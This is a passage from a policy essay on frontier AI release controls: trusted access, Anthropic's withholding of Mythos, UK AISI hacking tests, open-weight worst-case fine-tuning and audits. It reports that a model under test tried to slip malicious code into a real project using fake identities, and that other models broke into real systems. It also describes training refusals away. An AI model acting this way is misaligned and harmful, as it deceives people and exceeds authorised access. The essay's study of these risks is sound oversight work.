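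Critics can reasonably object that trusted access excludes many legitimate researchers. Chikungunya spreads in tropical and subtropical countries, yet the most capable model went first to organisations in the United States. An anonymous biosecurity expert told Gounder that the five cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the help that American and European researchers already get. Researchers in supported countries face limits too. Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in August, but those working in biology and chemistry still could not use any model above the Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some beneficial research, but the program offers relief only to select institutions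 that have service agreements with OpenAI.

This exclusion harms safety as well as fairness. Chan and colleagues argue that indiscriminate limits on biological AI hold back vaccines, diagnostics and pathogen surveillance, which also protect against attack. Defenders of trusted access can reply that excluded researchers in supported countries can still use weaker models, which are good enough to draft a grant application in an hour. That reply is only partly convincing, because making the weaker models more useful to honest scientists also makes them more useful to those who conceal their purpose.

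Another worry about trusted access is that, if the best models become essential to biology, whoever controls access to them will influence which laboratories succeed. Anthropic's rules for its free research credits show how a company might use that power. Applications undergo a biosecurity assessment, all decisions are final, and Anthropic may disqualify an applicant at its sole discretion for bad faith or concerns about compliance. These terms are normal for a gift but would be poor for access to a tool that a whole field relied on.

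The US government's involvement makes the choice less private, but that government answers to one country's voters, and foreign scientists would have little recourse if it shut them out. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for noticing these users and making the cases public. Gounder also quotes him stressing that these efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to evaluate models for biological risks. Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and a right of appeal would reduce the danger of arbitrary decisions. An independent auditor could also examine a sample of accepted and rejected applications, which would reveal more about this risk than another test of the model.

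The most serious objection is that people can turn to another model when one refuses. The reseller in the chikungunya case had already found a rival model for the questions that Claude refused. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name that model or reveal whether it answered, so outsiders cannot tell how much the refusals hindered the researchers. In one of the Chinese weapons cases, a military researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences also ran another model on an internal network.

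Other models can also acquire Claude's abilities. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of illicit distillation, or secretly collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models. Claude's safeguards do not transfer to these copies. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its rivals' copies sound dangerous, but if the finding is right, blocking biology questions does not keep biological ability from spreading. Anthropic detected no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the public cannot use, so restricting a whole model probably protects it better than filtering a single subject.

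Trusted access is still useful when people can switch to other models. People went to considerable trouble to reach Claude, which suggests that they thought it better than what they could get openly. A restriction delays them for as long as the restricted model stays ahead of the alternatives, and vaccine makers and other defenders can use the model in that time. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how much an openly released model adds to what an adversary could get from published sequences and search tools. The delay would be longer if every leading company imposed similar checks. Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected laboratories, but the reseller still found the one capable model with weaker safeguards that it needed.

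## Claude Mythos: held back after testing, then withheld from British testers

In April 2026, five months before it published the biology cases, Anthropic restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The purpose was to give software makers time to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. How much this achieved depends on how fast they fixed the flaws and how soon attackers could get a similar model elsewhere.

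### A release decision that followed from tests

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes how the company reached its decision. Early signs during training suggested that the model was unusually capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour before letting staff use it widely on 24 February. Further testing showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested it.

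On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale. Roughly 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. He considers the case for caution much stronger this time, because OpenAI had only a general worry about GPT-2, but Mythos Preview would have given anyone with a credit card working attacks on nearly all important software.

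Anthropic was not obliged to hold the model back. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its policy would probably have had no reason to object to a general release.

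The British government's testers also examined the model, and their results support Anthropic's description of its abilities. Some critics dismissed the restriction as publicity, though, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, and a company does gain from a reputation for building something too powerful to sell.

### What UK AISI measured

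UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intruder has to chain many steps together. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete control. It estimates the attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

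In May, the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The first version had finished it in 3 of 10, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

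A second simulation, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of progress. Its target is an industrial control system, and the newer version was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT systems, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also gave the newer version to its partners. The April results were therefore out of date within weeks, although the model's name had not changed.

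The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders watching for intruders and lacked common security tools. The tests also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had told it to attack and given it access to the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but that nobody could say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

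The missing alarms affect how dangerous a 30% success rate is. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance, an attacker who made five attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a monitored network, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and prevent the other four. However, the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at the cap. An attacker willing to pay for more computing could have done better than the tests suggest.

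UK AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The existing tests could no longer measure them properly, so the institute began building harder simulations with active defences. By December, two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). A law that made release depend on a particular test would have to allow for replacing that test every few months.

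### How much of a head start defenders got

By 2 June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Logan Graham of Anthropic, quoted by The Decoder, said partners sometimes found twice as many flaws in a few weeks as they would normally find in a year. He described the severity ratings as estimates.

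Repairs were slower. The website Gaugr reports that over 99% of the flaws Mythos found were still unpatched in mid-April. That figure is weakly sourced and dates from about a week into the programme, but Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Its update gives the number of flaws found but not the number fixed, although the value of a head start depends mainly on how many are fixed. Even a count of fixes would make the programme look somewhat more effective than it is, because an intruder may need only one remaining flaw.

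Anthropic directed the help to organisations where a fix would protect many people. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many partners also used the model to write patches and to check new software before release, which keeps some flaws from reaching customers.

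It is less clear how long the head start lasted. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But GPT-5.5 was already on general release, and the security firm XBOW found it close to Mythos Preview in tests of detecting flaws. Based on The Decoder's report of the results, Mythos Preview found roughly 92% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 found roughly 88%. XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

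The gap was wider on the hardest problems. Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in a security barrier in Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, where earlier models had produced only false alarms. Such flaws are valuable to attackers because so many people use the software. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably kept attackers from finding some rare and serious flaws, while doing little to stop them from finding ordinary ones with GPT-5.5.

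Anthropic's own restriction was also brief. On 2 June it wrote that it lacked safeguards strong enough to sell such abilities to the general public, and that as far as it knew, so did every other developer. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with additional safeguards. It offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners and, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026), had not designed it to be "safe for general use". Either Anthropic's safeguards improved a great deal in a few weeks, or it accepted more uncertainty than its statement had implied.

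The hackers whom Anthropic later caught were not using its Fable or Mythos models, which gives some support to the decision to hold Mythos Preview back. The US government was less confident in June, when it temporarily restricted both new models over a possible jailbreak that Anthropic described as narrow. Keeping Mythos Preview off the market for about two months was still a sensible precaution. It cost Anthropic some sales but let defenders begin work on thousands of flaws, even if most were still unfixed when the delay ended.

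Testing before release clearly affected this outcome, but Anthropic ran its own tests first and has not shown how much the outside results added. The decision was also entirely Anthropic's. Either Anthropic or a rival with the same results could have sold the model to everyone.

### When a test reaches real people

To find out the most a model can do, testers often switch off the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. Developers let UK AISI do this, which gives the institute a much better view of a model than a customer has. It also means the testers are handling a more dangerous system.

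In July 2026, UK AISI ran hacking tests with live internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards disabled. During one run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real, public software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer. UK AISI noticed on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system, and stopped all related evaluations. A person rejected the code, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. Its technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes, describes sustained activity from 25 to 28 July and reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts.

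This was a malfunction, since nobody was misusing the model. The companies had similar problems in their own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that a Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service.

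These incidents are a reason to regulate testers as well as developers. A law requiring testing would lead to more tests on models with their safeguards off, perhaps by firms with less experience than UK AISI. The law would need to set rules for containing the model, including when a test may use the live internet. Cutting the connection would make a test somewhat less realistic, but it would remove the most obvious route to other people's computers.

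### The missing test of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason.

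British officials suspected that American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. The US government had already cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, though it lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. It was also expanding its own testing arrangements, which included an order on voluntary tests before release.

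Access rules alone don't explain the decision. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI tested it. The July incident may have contributed, since Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests afterwards. But there is no direct evidence for this, and a general worry about outside testers would not explain why American testers got the new model.

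The institute could still study Fable 5.1 as any customer could. That version, which went on general sale the same day, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. But the institute missed the chance to examine the less restricted version and propose changes before launch. Ticong describes the extent of the earlier cooperation. In September 2025, Anthropic said that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information and early safeguards to attack. Their findings led the company to change its defences.

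A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. One missed model is weak evidence that the arrangement is collapsing. But the government could not tell the public why UK AISI had not received the model or whether it would receive the next one, and it had no power to demand an answer to either question.

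Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI and later co-wrote the 2026 proposal for frontier AI audits, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If he is right, the public lost the opinion of the stronger of the two government testers. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that a body dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, by contrast, expects Washington to guard its AI lead as a security asset and considers it "unserious" to base British strategy on UK AISI for more than another two years.

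### The British argument over compulsory testing

Britain had been considering a law for two years by then. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to testing before release, but the following year MPs found that the institute had been unable to get early access to some companies' models (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In a speech later in 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the voluntary agreements were working but needed legal force, and promised legislation the next year (Tech Monitor). In July 2025 a minister, Clark, was still promising an AI law (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By March 2026 the government had changed its mind, and the AI minister said that UK AISI needed no additional statutory powers (Hersey, 2026).

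That minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained the new position to MPs on 8 July (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had won this access by "capability, not statute". Companies cooperated, he said, because the institute's staff were good enough to be useful to them, and he saw no reason to replace a method that worked.

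Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, replied that UK AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed the suggestion that the institute had not evaluated the models properly. But when Maynard asked whether Britain could prevent a release, Narayan conceded, "We cannot stop those models". He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, and that society would have to become more resilient to both.

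Narayan's argument was strongest in July. Eight weeks later the institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1, although it was no less capable of testing than before. Skilled staff may persuade a company to share a model, but they cannot help much if it refuses for reasons unrelated to the quality of the testing. Narayan still said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought this overstated, and in any case a ban on development in Britain does nothing about models that companies develop abroad and sell to British customers.

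On 18 November the same committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises UK AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it lists in British law include the lack of a statutory right of access to models and of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

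A right of access that included enough time would have addressed Maynard's complaint about short testing windows. Only the power to halt deployment would amount to a release gate, and developers would have much more reason to resist that power.

In December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before release, and compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she contrasted more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide with UK AISI's £80 million. The ratio is about 25,000 to one, but most of the larger sum presumably pays for things like data centres, and testing a model doesn't require matching it.

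The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day. He told the BBC that a legal step could lead Britain to lose "access to the frontier models", leaving it to face the same threats without the best tools to defend itself. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports his view that the problem was "not as easy" as passing a law. According to Constantin, officials also feared that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

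Reynolds describes two possible losses, but one is more likely than the other. A developer that refused to sell in Britain would give up its revenue there. It might do so to escape a licensing system that could delay a launch for months, but it would have less reason to do so over a test it already accepts voluntarily. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, says Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain even though the developers are American.

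The danger to the institute's early access is more serious. Parliament could require a company to hand over a finished model, but it would be much harder to compel the informal help that made earlier tests so useful, such as access to early versions, details of the safeguards and engineers' answers to questions. A company that had shared all this voluntarily might give a regulator only what the law required. The government would then be guaranteed a minimum of information about every model but would know less about some of them than before.

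A British law might also have failed to secure access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations, so a duty attached to sales in Britain would have covered Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1, unless Parliament had explicitly included less restricted versions of the same model. Avoiding a law doesn't guarantee access either, since the American restrictions in June cut off British users even though Parliament had done nothing to provoke them. Reynolds has a good argument against a broad licensing scheme, but a weaker one against a narrow right for UK AISI to test models that companies are about to sell in Britain.

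The government would prefer an international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has kept open the option of introducing domestic protections before those talks finish. An agreement would avoid the problem of acting alone only if the United States and China joined, because most of the leading developers are based in those two countries.

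## Releasing a model's weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss and the open models of 2026

Anthropic could limit who used Claude Mythos Preview, monitor what they did with it and cut off their access. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, permanently gives up these controls.

A hosted model usually has two kinds of protection. Classifiers and account checks run on the developer's computers, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but users can remove it with further training, and for many open models somebody has already published an "uncensored" version. The check before release is therefore the developer's last chance to limit misuse. It also has to cover more than a check of a hosted model does, because other people could modify the model to make it more dangerous.

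Open weights also have benefits, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list as innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of power over AI. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI argues that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Zhang doubts that defenders will gain more than attackers, because a defender has to guard against every exploit while an attacker needs only one that works.

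### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of other recent open models had estimated the danger by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. Their team at OpenAI therefore privately tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible and measured the result.

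OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could train the model to reach the company's "High" capability threshold, either in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This threshold is close to Anthropic's lower one, CB-1.

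OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing power, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. It then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI described the procedure only in outline and did not release the altered models.

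The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, it scored one point above o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the High threshold. It scored below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests and remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the biology version did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with a browser.

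Training the model for hacking made little difference. It did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the improvement could be due to chance. Without hints, every model, including o3, failed every attempt in the simulated networks. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone using their own computers to search public code for flaws may be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably be detected.

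OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Outside experts also gave OpenAI feedback on the work, among them METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has studied AI systems that exploit software flaws. Test quality was a concern because a model with a browser can look up answers. In the published study, OpenAI blocked certain websites during testing and used an updated version of a virology test. It also added a new troubleshooting test based on protocols that PhD-level biologists had used and that were not available online.

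Wallace and colleagues concede that they used fairly little training material and simple tools, and that they did not try restoring the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out. "Worst case" therefore means the worst that one skilled team achieved with the methods of 2025. The weights will still be available when attackers have better methods. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian MPs that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

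An independent auditor with the same results would probably have approved the release. But producing those results requires the model's weights, a great deal of computing power and people who know how to train a frontier model. Few outside organisations have all three, so if a rule required worst-case tests, the developer would often run them and the auditor would check the work.

### Marginal risk and the sum of small steps

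OpenAI's second question comes from the argument that an open model's danger should be measured by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. Kapoor and colleagues turned this argument into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the risk that exists without open models, assesses the defences that exist without them, gives evidence of the marginal risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

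When Kapoor and colleagues applied this to misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that existing research could not establish the marginal risk, and that people who disagreed about the danger had often studied different steps with different assumptions. For example, one researcher might show that an open model explains how to grow a pathogen, while another points out that a textbook does too. Both can be right without showing how many more people would succeed with the model's help.

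The gpt-oss study followed part of this procedure, with a bias towards caution. OpenAI trained its own model for harmful tasks but compared it with open rivals that had received no such training, which probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do. Even so, the addition looked small, so withholding the weights would have denied attackers little they could not already download.

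The usual reply is that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each model raises the risk by 5% over the previous level. Every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution is minor, but after the tenth release the risk is about 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves, and want developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases reaches a high level of risk without any clear jump.

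An auditor could deal with this by measuring every release against a fixed starting point. If the limit were a 25% rise, the first four releases would pass, with a total rise of about 22%, and the fifth would fail at about 28%. All ten would pass under a rule that compared each model only with the one before.

The effect of stopping the fifth release on the risk depends on the sixth developer. If that developer can build only on what others have published, it reaches the level the fifth would have reached, and the series ends 55% above the start instead of 63%. If it would have produced its more capable model anyway, stopping the fifth release only delays the increase until that model appears. The second case seems more realistic in 2026, when several well-funded companies are training large open models independently. A fixed limit would therefore reduce the risk much more if it applied to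 most of these companies.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Safeguards that users cannot easily remove would ease this problem, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering the training data gives open models such safeguards. A user can train a model to stop refusing, but it is harder to supply knowledge that the model never acquired.

The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that halving the data had no substantial effect on gpt-oss, which did about as well in biology as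 its general ability would predict.

The results suggest that attackers may gain little by training the model on the missing biology text. But the comparison tests a reduction in biology data, not the complete removal of a dangerous subject, and a model can presumably still learn a fact from half as many documents.

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026. The company removed cyber-related data from the model's training but kept general coding data. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, according to AsiaOne.

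The model was still good at hacking after the reduction. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42 to run.

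Filtering is probably better suited to biology than to hacking. Much of the danger in biology depends on particular facts, which a developer can try to leave out of the training data. Hacking relies heavily on general skill at coding and long tasks, which customers want. OpenAI's failed attempt to improve gpt-oss at hacking supports this, since the main obstacle was the model's lack of general skill. Developers have been improving that skill in their models since then.

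### Describing the attacker before the test

Zhang's June 2026 paper proposing the six-attribute profile of attackers is aimed mainly at developers of open models, who would complete the profile before running any tests. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers file before a trial, which make it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result afterwards. A developer that found its model useful to a small criminal group could not then say it had only been worried about lone amateurs.

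The gpt-oss test shows why such a profile would help. OpenAI assumed an expert attacker with a large budget, but its biology threshold concerns novices. The two are compatible because an expert could alter the model and publish it for novices to use. A profile would have made this route explicit and raised the question of how much a novice could do with the altered model. The laboratory trial of 2025 showed that benchmarks can't measure this.

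Profiling would make an audit clearer, but it would not establish when to refuse a release. Zhang leaves the acceptable level of risk to future work and notes that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to restrict open releases, although government bodies recognise such restrictions as one of the strongest safeguards.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A restriction on a closed model can protect people only until open models catch up. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January.

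Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this range, as its weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5. UK AISI concludes that the gap has stayed about the same while the models anyone can download have become more capable. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. An open model matched the newer Mythos 5 on these simulated networks slightly sooner than that.

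The gap between open and closed models varies too much between tasks for a single figure to describe it. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, where developers cannot see the questions. Amazon (2026) reported a similar contrast when it released its open model, Ergo. On a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2%. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1%, Ergo 20.5% and Fable 72.6%. An open model can therefore match the best closed ones on a public test and still be far behind on the sustained work that a complicated attack requires.

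### What developers checked in three releases

In the autumn of 2026, developers in three countries released capable open models within about five weeks. Their published results show very different priorities.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Published results relevant to a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | October | Refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests; security companies tried it on defensive work |
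| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | November | 81.0% on an in-house hacking test, against 90.5% without data filtering; UK AISI published its own tests in December |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 1 December | Scores for coding, science and office work beside open and closed models |

Amazon's scores help customers and give a rough idea of general ability, but they do not measure how much the model would help an attacker. The other two companies each published a figure that bears more directly on misuse. Both figures describe the model as released, whereas OpenAI tested what its model could do after an attacker had modified it.

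Mistral's refusal rate, an average over hacking-related prompts from three public test sets, is particularly weak evidence for an open model because a user can retrain the model to refuse almost nothing. The rate may not predict much even for an unaltered model. In the same comparison, Mistral measured a refusal rate of 94% for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. But when UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations, according to The Decoder. This is probably because public test prompts sound malicious, while a real attack consists largely of ordinary technical instructions. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of UK AISI's hacking tasks either, so the testers did not need to alter it.

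A rule for open releases should also require tests on the final weights, because a model can change after its preview. Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month. A preview is a sensible precaution, since the company can still withdraw the model if people misuse it. But Mistral published the weights of a different version. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three weeks of extra training had raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. Its score on one test of work in a computer terminal rose from 28% to 41%. An auditor who had approved the preview would have approved a weaker model than the one people downloaded.

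### Whether a national rule only moves the source

Opponents of national audit rules argue that attackers will simply use a model from somewhere else. For example, if an American law had required an audit of open models and Amazon's Ergo had failed, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon reported. The law would have kept Amazon from releasing Ergo but done very little to limit attackers. Switching models also takes little effort, as the reseller showed when it sent a rival model the biology questions that Claude had refused.

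A national rule provides protection for roughly as long as the models it covers stay ahead of the best models it doesn't cover. An American rule covering Ergo would provide almost no time, while one covering the best closed American models would provide several months, and longer for very long tasks. The objection is therefore strong against a release gate on open models in a country that doesn't produce the best ones, and much weaker against audits of closed frontier models.

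It also implies that a Chinese rule could achieve more than a French or an American one, since the most capable open models are now mostly Chinese. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, AsiaOne reports. The measures were still a draft, and it is unclear whether they would cover the weights of a general-purpose model.

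Moonshot also aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is more than many developers have promised, but the limit rises each time a closed model advances the frontier, and Moonshot can then publish a more capable model without exceeding it. A company in this position will in effect follow the decisions of Anthropic and OpenAI a few months later, whatever conditions those companies attached to their own models.

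A country could instead regulate use, for example by forbidding cloud companies to host open models that had not passed an audit. This would cover foreign models and affect businesses that rent computing power openly. It would affect criminals less, because they could rent computing power abroad, and would barely affect a state agency with its own data centre.

Tests are still useful where a government can't prevent a release. Because the weights are public, UK AISI can study an open model without its developer's cooperation, which it could not do with Mythos 5.1. Tests of closed models also show what open models may soon be able to do. Mythos 5 came out in June, and the institute estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, which suggested an open equivalent would arrive between October and January. Software makers that took the estimate seriously had at least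 three months to fix their most important flaws before anyone could download a model of that ability.

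## Independent auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and a proposed standard

Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model properly. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside researchers work inside their companies.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a standard for frontier AI audits that can be used to judge these arrangements. The group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now do this work. These staff know the practical difficulties, but their employers would also gain from a rule requiring more audits.

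### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would judge the company by the law, industry best practice and its own safety policy.

A company's own policy is a low standard for an audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%. It is useful for an auditor to confirm that a developer followed such a policy, but this doesn't show that the developer is careful enough.

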